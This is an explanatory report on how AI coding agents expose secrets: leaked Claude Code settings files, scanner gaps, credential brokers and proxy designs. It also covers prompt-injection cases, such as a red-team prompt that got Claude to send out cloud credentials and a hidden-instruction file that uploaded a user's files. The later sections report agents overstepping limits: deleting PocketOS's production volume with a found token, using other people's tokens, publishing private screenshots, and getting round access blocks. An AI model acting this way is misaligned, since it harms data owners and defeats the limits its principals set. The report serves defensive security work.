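Claude Code tries to keep this file private by adding it to a list of files that git ignores, but the list belongs to one user on one computer. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* quotes the security company Apiiro as saying that the list doesn't protect a copy of the project on another machine, a folder that later becomes a repository, or a file that somebody has already committed. In those cases, the next upload can publish the password along with the code.

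Apiiro searched public GitHub in early November 2026 and found 104,185 copies of the file where Claude Code saves approvals. Of these, 1,122 (1.1%) held at least one secret, and together they held 1,379 different secrets. According to iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets*, the total rose to 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories when Apiiro also searched older versions of the file, saved chat transcripts, and a settings file that teams share on purpose.

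More than a third of the 1,379 secrets gave direct access to a database. One was the owner's password for the database of a medical records app. Apiiro did not test whether the secrets still worked, but one organisation it warned confirmed that its key did.

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code at Anthropic, argued in a reply on the forum Hacker News that git ignores the file whenever Claude Code creates it, so people must have created and committed the exposed copies by hand (Slashdot, *Claude Code's 'Don't Ask Again' File Exposes Passwords and Keys*, 2026). He recommended secret scanning and Claude Code's auto mode, which doesn't require users to maintain permission rules. He agreed with a reader that auto mode can still ask about a sensitive command and save it. Anthropic plans to try basic secret scanning and changes to auto mode, though Cherny said these might not solve the problem.

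Two findings count against the claim that people created the files by hand. Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026) reports that GitGuardian checked about 3,000 of the leaks and found every secret in a rule in exactly the form that the permission prompt writes. This is strong evidence that Claude Code wrote the rules. Apiiro also traced 1,105 repositories, and in 539 of them a commit that listed Claude as co-author had changed the file. This suggests that Claude Code often committed the file as well, although those commits may not be the ones that first published it.

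GitGuardian's own count covers everything uploaded from January 2025 to 7 November 2026, including files that developers have since deleted. GitGuardian found 31,088 different credentials in these settings files, of which 5,343 worked when it detected them. The monthly number fell from 12,535 in April 2026 to 959 in October, and GitGuardian doesn't know why. Wider use of auto mode could have caused the drop, since fewer prompts produce fewer saved rules, but nobody has shown that it did.

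The same file can also become public through npm, where developers publish reusable JavaScript code. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reports that the security company Lakera scanned roughly 46,500 npm packages and found the settings file in 428 of them. Of those files, 33 contained live credentials.

### Why scanners miss an ordinary password

Apiiro ran Gitleaks and TruffleHog on the 1,122 files that held secrets. Gitleaks flagged 564 and TruffleHog 643, so each missed more than 40%. They often flagged different files, so running both is much better than running one, but together they still missed 215 files, about a fifth of the total.

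The password `harbour7` matches no key format and is too short for an entropy check. A person recognises it as a password only because it follows `PGPASSWORD=`, the setting that gives the database program its password. A scanner could have a rule for that setting, but it would need another for every other program that takes a password in its command. Such rules would also flag harmless placeholders in documentation.

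Developers can avoid the problem by keeping the password out of the command. If the command is `PGPASSWORD=$SHOP_DB_PASSWORD psql`, the shell fills in the password when the command runs, and the saved rule contains only the variable's name. Apiiro also recommends approving a general pattern instead of an exact command. That keeps the secret out of the file, but a loose pattern lets the agent run more commands without asking.

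### Why deleting the secret is not enough

Git keeps old versions of files. If the shop's developer deletes the settings file and commits the change, anyone can still open the earlier commit and read the password. Every clone (a full copy on another computer) and every fork (a copy under another GitHub account) contains the same history. Apiiro found 211 public duplicates of the affected files.

Rewriting a repository's history and uploading it over the old version doesn't reliably remove a secret, because a public archive logs every public commit on GitHub, including those that developers later try to delete. According to the newsletter tl;dr sec, the researcher Sharon Brizinov used these logs to scan every such overwrite since 2020. He earned $25,000 in bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay for reports of security flaws, for the secrets he found.

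Copies of secrets also end up outside git. Developers often distribute programs as Docker images, which contain everything a program needs to run. GitGuardian found 613 secrets from the Claude Code settings files in public images, and one token for the web services company Cloudflare appeared in 559 versions of a single image. Deleting the settings file from the repository does not remove the secrets from images that are already public.

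A key that never leaves the developer's computer can still have many copies. In late 2025, malware called Shai-Hulud 2 spread through npm packages and collected secrets from infected machines. GitGuardian analysed data from 6,943 of those machines and found each working secret in about eight places on the same machine.

### How long leaked keys keep working

The only sure way to make all these copies useless is to revoke the key, which means telling the service to stop accepting it, but many owners never do. GitGuardian retested secrets that had worked in 2022 and found that more than 64% still worked in January 2026. Almost 70% had still worked a year earlier, so fewer than one in ten of those stopped working during the year. Some of the secrets that still work probably belong to test accounts or abandoned projects, where a thief could do little harm.

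Sonar's *Your secrets are leaking to AI coding agents* cites a 2025 report by the telecommunications company Verizon, which gives a median of 94 days to deal with a secret leaked in a public repository. That can't be the median for all leaked secrets if most of them still work after about four years. Verizon's figure may cover only the secrets that somebody eventually dealt with.

Owners often delay revoking a leaked key because it may be in use in several places, and every program that still relies on it would break. A thief can use the key in the meantime. GitGuardian's free service emails developers as soon as it detects a secret in their public commits, and it sent 2.5 million of these alerts in 2025. Criminals can scan the same commits just as quickly, so the shop should assume that someone copied its key the moment it became public.

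### What to do after a leak

The shop should revoke the leaked payment key first, even though refunds will stop until a new one is in place. In routine replacement, known as rotation, the shop issues a new key, moves its programs over to it and only then revokes the old one. That avoids an interruption, but after a leak it would give the thief more time to use the leaked key.

Next, the shop issues a replacement and stores it where the handler can fetch it. The new key should not go into the file that leaked the old one. If the developer puts the new key in the same command and approves that command, Claude Code will save the new key too.

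The shop then checks the payment processor's logs for refunds it didn't make, requests from unfamiliar addresses, and any new keys or accounts. A thief who used the leaked key to create another may still have access after the shop revokes the leaked one. The check has to go back to the day the key became public, rather than the day somebody noticed the leak. In half of the repositories that Apiiro examined, the settings file had been public for at least 217 days. If a service keeps its logs for 90 days, they would not cover most of that time.

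Cleaning the files comes last, because it doesn't stop anyone who already has the key. The developer removes the secret from the settings file, tells git to stop tracking the file, and adds its name to the project's ignore list, which is copied with the repository. The shop should release new versions of any packages and images that contain the file, and withdraw the old ones.

### Catching a secret earlier

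Developers can scan changes for keys with a pre-commit hook, a small program that git runs before each commit. If the hook finds something that looks like a key, it stops the commit, so the key never enters the history. But the hook has to be installed on each computer, and developers can skip it.

The host can repeat the check when the commits arrive, where a single developer can't simply turn it off. GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* describes two checks. One scans each upload for secrets. The other rejects any upload that adds a file with a forbidden name, such as `.claude/settings.local.json`. The second check would stop `harbour7` because it doesn't need to recognise the password. But it applies only to newly added files, so a project that already tracks the settings file has to remove it first.

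If a key gets through anyway, the company that issued it can revoke it without waiting for the owner. GitHub scans public repositories for keys in participating providers' formats and reports each match to the provider. The provider checks that the key is real, then revokes it or warns the customer. This works only for keys that a scanner can recognise and trace to a provider, so it wouldn't help with the shop's database password. A provider may also hesitate to revoke a key that a customer's business depends on.

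Warnings alone often achieve little. The security company Wiz found verified leaks at 65% of 50 leading AI companies. ITPro's *GitHub is awash with leaked AI company secrets* (2025) reports that in half the cases, Wiz's warning went unanswered or didn't get through. GitGuardian and Google studied leaked private keys, some of which belonged to the certificates that prove a website's identity. GitGuardian sent more than 4,000 emails to 600 organisations, and fewer than 10% replied. The certificates stayed valid until the researchers contacted the authorities that had issued them.

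Decoy credentials help detect theft. The shop could put a fake cloud key next to the real keys in a configuration file. The fake key gives no access, but it sets off an alarm when anyone tries it. No program needs the decoy, so an alarm suggests that somebody has copied the file. An agent that reads the whole file and tries the keys would also set off the alarm, and the shop would want to know that too. A decoy can't stop a thief from using the real keys, and it gives no warning if the thief tries only those.

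### How a token's lifetime limits a leak

A token that expires limits the damage even if nobody notices the leak. Suppose a token lasts an hour, a thief starts using it 10 minutes after it leaks, and the shop never revokes it. If the token leaks as soon as it is issued, the thief has 50 minutes to use it. If it leaks 30 minutes after it is issued, the thief has 20 minutes, and if it leaks after more than 50 minutes, it expires before the thief can use it. The averages below assume the leak is equally likely at any point in the token's life.

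| Token's lifetime | Longest possible misuse | Average misuse | Leaks that are useless to the thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 5 minutes | 50 seconds | 67% |
| 1 hour | 50 minutes | 21 minutes | 17% |
| 24 hours | 23 hours 50 minutes | 11 hours 50 minutes | 0.7% |

A key without an expiry date that the shop revokes after 94 days would give the same thief almost all of those 94 days.

Shortening a token's lifetime doesn't reduce the harm proportionally. A script can issue hundreds of refunds in five minutes, so a short lifetime protects better against slow misuse, such as reading new orders every day, than against quick theft. The time limit also stops protecting the account if a refresh token leaks, as one did from the Google Workspace skill.

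The shop's software must also prove its identity when it requests a new token. If it uses a permanent password stored in the same configuration file, a thief can take the password and request tokens too. GitGuardian recommends replacing such passwords with systems based on SPIFFE, a standard under which the infrastructure verifies each running program and issues it a proof of identity. The program uses that proof to obtain short-lived access, so the developer has no permanent key to paste into a file.

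## Can an assistant use a key it never sees?

Short-lived tokens limit how long a thief can use a stolen copy. A credential broker holds the keys outside the agent's process, so the agent never has a copy.

### A refund through a broker

Suppose the shop's assistant has to refund order 4417. An administrator has already set up a connector, a record with the payment processor's address, the key, and the part of the request where the key belongs. In the design that Kenney and colleagues tested, the agent's code receives only a list of connector names. With such a broker, the refund could take five steps:

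1. The agent writes a tool call that names the connector and describes the refund, such as `{"connector": "shop-payments", "path": "/refunds", "body": {"order_id": "4417", "amount": "32.00"}}`.
2. The broker looks up the connector and checks that the request is going to the payment processor. It refuses any other destination.
3. The broker discards any authorization header that the agent wrote and adds the real key.
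4. The broker sends the request over an encrypted connection and waits for the response.
5. The broker removes the key and any other secrets from the response and returns the rest to the agent.

The model reads the refund's number and status and reports them to the customer. If an attacker uses a delivery note to request the payment key, the model can reveal only the name `shop-payments`.

Brokers differ in how much of the request they check. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a research prototype that also restricts the form of the request. The agent first asks for permission to make one kind of call, and the broker issues a handle that works only in the current session. For each call, the broker compares the HTTP method, host and path with that permission, then checks the size and structure of the body. The shop could use this check to allow an order number and an amount but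 no field for a different bank account. Each call also carries a sequence number, a one-time value and a timestamp, so nobody can record a call and send it again.

### Three ways to give an agent a key

The simplest way to supply the key is to put it in an environment variable where the agent runs. Instructions for many agent frameworks still call for this, without encryption, according to the survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026). Running the agent in a container, an isolated package with its own files and settings, doesn't hide the key. *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind* (Winterford, Vakil and colleagues, 2025) showed that a standard Docker command for inspecting a container displays the variable's value.

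Alternatively, the handler can fetch the key at run time, after the model has chosen the call. Auth0 argues that the key can then safely be on the same machine as the agent, and even in the same process, as long as it never enters the context. This is true of the shop's assistant if its only tools look up orders, issue refunds and send email, because none of them can read the handler's memory. But if an agent can run commands next to the handler, the key isn't safe, because a single command can list every environment variable and the output goes into the context.

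A broker outside the sandbox closes that gap, because no command inside the sandbox can reach the key.

| Arrangement | Can the model read the key? | Can code that the agent runs read it? | What an attacker who controls the agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment variable in the sandbox | Yes, as soon as a command prints it | Yes | The key, which works from anywhere until somebody revokes it |
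| Handler fetches the key at run time | No, unless a result or error contains it | Only if it can reach the handler's environment or the secret store | The calls that the tool allows, and the key if the agent's code can reach it |
| Broker adds the key outside the sandbox | No, unless the service sends it back | No, with the same exception | Requests to the permitted destination while the agent has access to the broker |

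Anthropic moved its hosted agent service to the third arrangement. *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that code written by Claude originally ran in the same container as the credentials, so a prompt injection only had to get Claude to read its own environment. An attacker with those tokens could start new, unrestricted sessions. Tokens with narrower permissions would have reduced the damage, but Anthropic didn't want to rely on assumptions about what increasingly capable models couldn't do with them. It put the tokens in a vault outside the sandbox, and a proxy now fetches them when Claude calls a tool.

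Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise that gave the company another reason not to depend on the model's judgement. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude a prompt that included an instruction to send a file of cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The instruction came from the user, so the model had little reason to treat it as an attack.

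### Placeholders for programs that expect a key

Many command-line programs read their key from an environment variable and cannot name a connector. Several products therefore fill the variable with a harmless placeholder, which a proxy replaces with the real key as the request leaves the sandbox. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* describes a version in which the developer lists the hosts that may receive each key and can restrict the replacement to request headers. According to Anthropic, the header restriction reduces exposure because agents often assemble request bodies from the material they are working on.

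OpenAI's *Shell* documents a similar feature for the containers in which OpenAI's models run commands. The model and the container have only a name such as `$API_KEY`, and a separate program adds the actual key to requests to approved domains. Docker, whose software runs containers, offers the same arrangement on a developer's own computer. According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, the key normally stays in the operating system's keychain, and a proxy overwrites the authorization header in outgoing requests. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a security design for healthcare agents in which a small proxy runs alongside each agent. That proxy also holds the key for the language model, so the agent cannot leak it. OpenClaw also has such a proxy, but it is off by default.

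Placeholders don't work with every program. Some programs check the key's format when they start and reject a string that looks wrong. For these, Varlock's *Credential proxy*, the documentation for a developer tool, suggests a placeholder in the same format as a real key. Other programs, including many for Amazon's cloud, use the key to sign requests instead of sending it, and a signature computed from a placeholder is invalid.

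The proxy also has to decrypt a request before it can insert a key, which lets its operator read the contents. The security company Pluto Security points out that Anthropic can therefore inspect everything that agents on its hosted service send to the internet. For the shop, that would include customers' names and addresses.

SSH, a protocol for running commands on other computers, needs a different solution because it has no header to fill in. Docker keeps the private key on the host and lets programs in the sandbox request signatures from the host. They cannot copy the key, but any of them can use it to log in wherever the network rules permit. Jin and colleagues rejected this approach as too hard to limit. Their broker accepts only approved commands, checks the server's cryptographic identity against a stored copy, and then runs the remote command itself.

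Product descriptions can be unclear about which arrangement a product uses. NVIDIA says that agent code in its OpenShell system never receives real key values, but it also says that the agent receives credentials as environment variables when its sandbox starts. If those variables contain real values, code in the sandbox can read them. A developer can check by printing the variable for a test key.

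### Sixteen probes of a working broker

Kenney and colleagues list four properties that a broker should have:

- Non-observability means that code run by the agent cannot find the key in its environment, in the requests it prepares or in the usual credential files.
- Origin binding means that the broker attaches the key only to requests for the connector's configured address.
- No ambient identity means that the sandbox has no other cloud account to fall back on. Cloud machines often have one, because programs on them can request a token from an internal "metadata" address.
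- Centralized lifecycle means that administrators manage the state, type and permissions of all connectors in one place, and that the agent receives this information without the secret.

On 27 September 2026, they ran two experiments on Corvic Security Vault, a product of their employer. In each, they gave Python code in the product's sandbox a single connector, first for the St. Louis Federal Reserve's data service and then for GitHub. They wrote down the expected outcome of each probe in advance.

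The design needed a positive control, in which an authenticated request to the connector's own address had to succeed, and negative controls, in which requests to other addresses had to arrive without the key. The negative controls alone would prove little, since a broker that never attached a key would pass them too.

All 16 probes had the expected outcome. GitHub returned the account's identity even though the code had supplied no key. None of the sandbox's 20 environment variables looked like a secret, and none of the 12 credential files the researchers looked for existed. The request the code prepared for GitHub had no authorization header, so the broker must have added one later, outside the process.

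The code also contacted three echo services, which send back whatever a request contains, and none of them returned a key. In both experiments, OpenAI's API rejected a request because it lacked authentication, which suggests that the broker did not attach the connector's key to it. Requests to the metadata addresses of two cloud providers timed out after six seconds.

The first connector failed because it was set to put the key in the authorization header, while the Federal Reserve's service expects it as a parameter in the web address. The service replied that the key was missing. Kenney and colleagues recorded this separately from the 16 security probes, as a configuration fault with no leak. The failure still weakens the first experiment. Without a successful call, the echo services may have received no key because the broker wasn't attaching it at all. Only the GitHub experiment had a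 working positive control.

The published results also include no probe of the fourth property, central management. Kenney and colleagues list several other things they did not test:

- redirects, which send a request on to another address
- DNS rebinding, in which an attacker changes the machine that a domain name points to
- whether an agent could capture tokens when OAuth renews them
- session data in MCP, and tools that control a web browser
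- a hostile or compromised service at the connector's own address

They also did not verify how the product encrypts keys, separates customers or limits its administrators' access. They chose the probes by hand and report no repeated trials, so the result of 16 out of 16 shows that the broker worked in these cases but can't be used to estimate how often it would fail.

### Tests of other brokers

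Jin and colleagues compared their prototype broker with two setups that gave the agent its secrets directly. They used fixed prompts and real HTTP and SSH services on a local machine. When a prompt asked for the API key, the key leaked in every trial of the two direct setups and in no trial with the broker. No SSH key leaked in any setup.

They also tried to make the agent use its credentials on forbidden hosts or for forbidden commands. These attempts failed in all three setups, including those without a broker, so the experiment cannot show whether the broker's limits on use made a difference. The broker added a median of 0.149 milliseconds to an HTTP request. A broker on another machine would add more, but the shop's customers probably wouldn't notice a few milliseconds during a refund.

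In the spring of 2026, researchers at Pluto Security created agents on Anthropic's hosted service and searched the sandbox from within. They found no vault tokens, and every attempt to get around the network proxy failed, as did a request to the cloud metadata address. They could read ordinary environment variables, attached files and the system prompt, so the vault does not protect a key that a developer puts in any of these. The vault test covered tokens for MCP servers and does not show how well the newer placeholder variables work.

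### How a key can escape from its destination

Without destination binding, a hostile web page could steal the key by telling the agent to contact the attacker's site through the payment connector, because the broker would attach the key to the request. Anthropic's service lets developers make a stored key "unrestricted", which allows the proxy to insert it into requests to any host that the sandbox's network rules permit. Pluto Security found that those rules allowed the whole internet by default. With both settings unrestricted, an agent could send the placeholder to an attacker's server, and the proxy would replace it with the real key. Anthropic strongly recommends listing the permitted hosts.

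If a binding checks only the first address, a redirect can still send the key to another host. A web service can answer a request with a redirect to a different address, and many programs then repeat the request there automatically. If the program includes the authorization header again, the second host receives the key. OSV's *CVE-2026-49949* (2026) records this flaw in CodexBar, which forwarded cookies and other credentials when a redirect led to another host or to an unencrypted connection. A broker can avoid this by refusing to follow redirects or by checking each new address against the connector before repeating the request.

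A key can also be stolen on the way to its destination. Rapid7 describes a flaw in Strands Agents Tools, a library of tools for agents. An attacker could influence the model to send requests through a proxy under the attacker's control, which could then obtain the configured credentials. The model should therefore have no control over which proxy a request uses. Varlock's proxy also verifies the receiving server's certificate before it inserts a key, and never inserts one into an unencrypted request.

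A permitted host can send the key back in its response. OpenAI's example binds a dummy secret to an echo service, has the model call the service with the secret in a header, and asks the model what it sees. OpenAI states that real values do not appear in the model's context, but doesn't explain what would keep the echoed secret out. The program that adds the key would have to remove it from the response.

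Varlock does remove keys from responses, but it discloses several limits. Its proxy searches only for exact copies of the key in uncompressed text responses of up to two megabytes. The agent can avoid this search by asking the service to compress its response. The proxy also misses a key that the service has shortened or encoded differently. Few ordinary services repeat the caller's key, but debugging pages and some error messages do. Varlock therefore advises binding a key only to hosts that will not return it.

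Some services exchange one credential for another. For example, a program might send a stored secret to a login address and receive a session token for later requests. Anthropic's proxy replaces placeholders only in outgoing requests, so the new token arrives in the sandbox unredacted. The agent then has a working token, even though it never had the stored secret. Anthropic advises developers to make this exchange themselves and store the resulting token in the vault. Docker can handle the exchange on the host for the agents it supports, but it also has an option that passes the real token into the sandbox.

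Binding a key to a host does not control whose account receives the data. In a case that a third party reported to Anthropic, a malicious file contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because Anthropic's own API was a permitted destination. Anthropic fixed this by rejecting requests that carry any credential except the session's own. A broker that discards the agent's authorization header, as in the third step of the refund, also blocks a key supplied in that header.

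### Who controls the broker

A binding protects the key only from people and programs that can't change the binding. Solace's *Secrets and Variables*, which documents a platform for agents, warns that anyone who can publish a skill to an agent chooses both the credentials the skill uses and the addresses it contacts. An attacker with that permission could send the payment key to another server without breaking any rule. The shop should review changes to connectors as carefully as changes to its payment code, and block the agent's access to the configuration.

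Varlock's proxy runs on the same machine and under the same user account as the agent. It rejects the agent's requests to reload its rules, but it identifies the agent by markers that the agent can remove. The agent could also bypass the proxy and read the secrets from wherever the user stores them. Varlock recommends adding a sandbox to separate the agent from the proxy.

A broker also collects many keys in one place, which makes it attractive to thieves. Kenney and colleagues cite an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and applications. In June 2024 the company disclosed that it had detected unauthorized access to secrets stored for applications on its platform, and it advised those affected to replace those secrets. Even one gateway built for this purpose stores credentials in plain text unless the operator turns on its encrypted vault, according to its guide, *Credentials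 & Connections*.

### A harmful call does not need the key

The main objection to brokers is that an agent can do harm without reading a key. If text in a delivery note leads the shop's assistant to refund an order, the broker adds the key as it would for any other refund.

ZenML, which makes software for running machine-learning systems, acknowledges that an agent using its demonstration broker can read the token that gives it access to the proxy, so a prompt injection could make the agent call the proxy directly. The service's real key stays safe, but the token does not limit which requests the agent may send to a permitted host.

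Kenney and colleagues make the same point by scoring eight threats before and after adding a broker. They rated each threat's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplied the two, so the maximum score is 25.

| Threat | Without a broker | With a broker |
|---|---|---|
| A user pastes a secret into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| The agent sends a credential to another address | 20 | 4 |
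| The agent's code finds a credential | 20 | 4 |
| A connector has too many permissions | 20 | 15 |
| A thief reuses a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Logs or errors leak a secret | 16 | 8 |
| An administrator configures a connector wrongly | 9 | 6 |

The score for connectors with too many permissions falls by only a quarter, the smallest proportional drop in the table. A broker doesn't change what the payment processor lets the key do, so a key that can refund any order still can. The score for prompt injection falls by about half, since an attacker can no longer steal the key but can still influence which calls the agent makes.

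The scores are the judgement of people who sell a broker. Users can still paste a key into the chat when a connector exists, so one of the largest drops, to a score of 4, is plausible only if they use the connector instead or the chat blocks keys.

The broker makes an attack on the shop harder to continue. A thief with the payment key could issue refunds from any computer until the shop revoked the key. An attacker who can only mislead the assistant has to send every refund through the broker, where the shop can log the requests and switch off the connector. But one large refund may be enough for the attacker, and preventing it requires narrower permissions or a policy check on the amount.

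Kenney and colleagues think the most valuable next step is a test with an established prompt-injection benchmark. It would run the same attacks against an agent that uses a broker and count the harmful calls that still go through. The measured count would replace the estimated 12 in their table.

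## Why do assistants make calls that nobody asked for?

The shop's assistant can request a refund that no customer wanted, even if the payment key is hidden from it. Suppose a customer asks only where a late parcel is, and the assistant refunds the order. The refund could have any of four causes, which the shop can tell apart by asking who supplied the goal of the call and who supplied the authority to carry it out.

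| Cause | Why the assistant issues the refund | Who supplied the goal | Who supplied the authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overextended task | It treats a refund as part of dealing with a late parcel | The customer, but the agent stretched the request | The shop, through the refund tool |
| Found credential | It has no refund tool, but it finds the payment key in a configuration file | The customer, but the agent stretched the request | Nobody, since the shop issued the key for another purpose |
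| Hostile text | The delivery notes tell it to refund the order | Whoever wrote the notes | The shop, through the refund tool |
| Misleading tool description | The description of a parcel-tracking tool tells it to refund every late parcel | The tool's publisher | The shop, through the refund tool |

Hostile text and misleading tool descriptions both give the assistant a goal from outside, but different people write them. Anyone who places an order can write a delivery note, while only a tool's publisher can write its description, and the shop chose to connect that tool. Knowing the cause also helps the shop choose a fix. For example, removing stray keys from its files keeps the assistant from finding them, but the assistant can still misuse the refund tool it already has.

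### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its database ran on Railway, a cloud hosting company. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which he posted on X.

On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a Railway volume, the storage space where a database keeps its files. The deletion required a token, which the agent found in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.

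The agent sent the token in a single HTTP request, and Railway's API deleted the volume in nine seconds without requiring confirmation. The volume belonged to the production environment, the live system that PocketOS's customers were using.

The next morning, people came to collect rental cars and the companies had no record of their bookings. The newest backup that PocketOS could restore was three months old. Crane spent the day helping PocketOS's customers rebuild their reservations from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell PocketOS whether it could recover the data. Railway recovered it on 27 April, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

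Some early accounts of the deletion are still in circulation. One in the AI Incident Database dates it to Friday 25 April, although 25 April was a Saturday, and ends when PocketOS was still working from the old backup.

PocketOS had given the agent the staging task, and the agent went beyond it by adding the deletion. The agent had found the token, which nobody had given it for either purpose. No outsider was involved in the incident.

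### Who was responsible?

Crane blamed Cursor and Railway. Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive commands, and PocketOS had written safety rules into its project, but neither stopped the agent. Crane considered Railway's failures worse. Railway's API deleted live data without confirmation, Railway kept backups in the same volume as the data, and a token made for managing domains could delete a database. Crane argued that instructions to a model are only advice, so the API and the token system have to enforce the limits.

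Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on the company's blog. The agent's deletion request carried a valid token, and the API treated it like a request from any other script. Abdelwahab wrote that nobody had told the agent to delete a database, but he accepted that Railway had made mistakes. Users had 48 hours to undo a deletion made in the dashboard but no time to undo one made through the API.

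Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers, but Abdelwahab replied that Railway also offered tokens limited to a single workspace, project or environment. PocketOS's token, he said, was the broadest kind, with access to the whole account. He conceded that the page for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious.

A token restricted to staging should have prevented the loss. But Crane also complained that tokens could not be limited by operation, and the narrower tokens that Abdelwahab lists are limited only by where they work. PocketOS needed to manage the domains of its live service, and a production token of the kind Abdelwahab describes might still have been able to delete the production volume. Railway's OAuth access has finer permissions, but Railway designed it for outside applications.

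PocketOS had also kept a long-lived token in a file that the agent could read, and it had no recent copy of its database outside Railway. Crane said the company would never have stored the token if it had known what the token could do. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the incident.

### Were the backups gone?

Crane reasonably believed that the backups had disappeared with the volume. Railway's documentation said that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and PocketOS could no longer see any recent ones.

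According to Abdelwahab, Railway also keeps off-site copies of every customer's data for disasters such as a data-centre fire. The API call had extended the deletion to the backups, which made them look unavailable in the dashboard. PocketOS could not see or restore the off-site copies itself, so for three days it had to work as if they did not exist.

Railway then changed its API to match the dashboard. A volume deleted through the API now stays recoverable for 48 hours, according to Railway's *Changelog #0288*. The company also delayed backup deletion. Under the new rule, PocketOS could have undone the deletion that afternoon, but its service would probably still have gone down for a while.

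Abdelwahab also recommends that agents use Railway's MCP server, which leaves no token on the user's disk. His claim that its fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue goes too far, because an agent can call a permitted tool for a bad reason. The agent at PocketOS had also bypassed the routes that Railway designed for agents and called the API directly.

### What the agent's "confession" is worth

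When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only staging. Crane presented this as the agent's own testimony, and heise online's *AI agent deletes data* called it a detailed confession.

A model writes such an answer as it writes any other text, by predicting what is likely to follow. By then the conversation contained the deletion, the safety rules and a question about what had gone wrong. An apology that said which rules the deletion had broken was likely whatever had led to the call, so the answer is not evidence of the agent's reasons.

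Some of the agent's statements can be checked in other ways. For instance, a log of the tool calls would show whether the agent opened Railway's documentation before the deletion, but could not show that it "guessed". Crane's post includes the command and the later answer, but not the agent's output in between.

One of the rules also did not literally cover the deletion, although the answer suggests it did. As the agent quoted it, the rule forbade destructive git commands unless the user asked for them, but the deletion was a request to Railway's API. A rule listing dangerous commands would have covered the deletion only if its author had anticipated that request.

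### Screenshots in public, and a way round a restriction

An agent can do damage while completing exactly the task it was given. TechRadar's *AI models are sharing sensitive data from tech companies* reports on PixelLeak, which the company Glow Security discovered and named. Developers had changed how some software looked and asked their agents to prove that the change worked. Reviewers wanted before-and-after pictures.

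People can attach images to a proposed change on GitHub's website, but coding agents usually work through text commands, which had no way to attach them. Images stored in a private repository would not display, because GitHub's image service fetches pictures without logging in. So the agents created public repositories and put the screenshots there.

Glow found more than 13,000 screenshots from 343 organisations in over 900 repositories. One set, from a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, showed a utility company's billing records. The agent had uploaded it to the developer's personal GitHub account, where the manufacturer's security team did not notice it. Only some of the screenshots contained sensitive material, and Glow's figures don't show how often agents behave this way.

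The agent got both its goal and its authority from the developer, whose account was allowed to create public repositories. In one case, the agent explained that reviewers had to see the images and that the project's own repository could contain only a single web page. A new public repository met both conditions, but it violated the requirement to keep the company's work private, which apparently nobody had written down. The choice of tool also contributed, since developers in about a third of the organisations were using gitshot, a small tool that publishes screenshots for review.

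The NordLayer case that TechRadar reported raises a different problem. An employee suggested using an API token to get round an assistant's restricted connection to Confluence, the company's internal documentation system.

The user asked for these calls, but the company had not agreed to them. The employee could set the goal and probably provide a token with their own access, but had no evident right to lift a restriction on what the assistant could read. It is unclear from the report whether the block was deliberate or a fault. NordLayer's Vakaris Noreika points out that agents don't know a company's rules unless somebody provides them. Even an assistant that followed its user perfectly would have broken the restriction here, so the company would have to enforce it in Confluence itself, for example by controlling who can create tokens.

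### Credentials and openings found along the way

Anthropic had seen signs of the PocketOS problem in its own tests. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic described the model as well aligned overall but noted an increase in "overly agentic behavior" when it operated a computer. Anthropic said the increase was not enough to affect its decision to release the model.

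*Claude Opus 4.6 is Smarter*, a video commentary by Papirus on the model's system card, describes two examples. In one, the model had to propose a change on GitHub but was not logged in. Instead of asking the user, it searched the system, found another person's access token and used it. In the other, it lacked a tool for searching an internal knowledge base, so it used a Slack token it had found to message a bot. In both cases the user's goal was legitimate, but the model used a credential that nobody had given it for the task. These examples don't show how often this happens, and Anthropic has since released newer models.

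Models from other companies have done the same. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI's agents used third parties' publicly exposed credentials during an attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. eSecurity Planet reports that the agents entered four accounts this way.

An agent doesn't always need a credential, because some services fail to check who may do what. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* describes a test in which the security company Aikido recreated an incident reported by an Australian software developer. An OpenClaw agent running on Opus 4.6 had access to a simulated gym's booking system. In nine of ten runs, it bypassed the limit on how early members could book. In two runs, it also cancelled another member's reservation, which the system should not have allowed. The gym needed to check permissions on its own server, and removing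 stray tokens would not have helped.

The best-known case of this kind is harder to classify. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending when it gained access to files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), OpenAI said that its models "took actions we did not intend" and that its review found no evidence of access to patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent had got around blocks that denied it access, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

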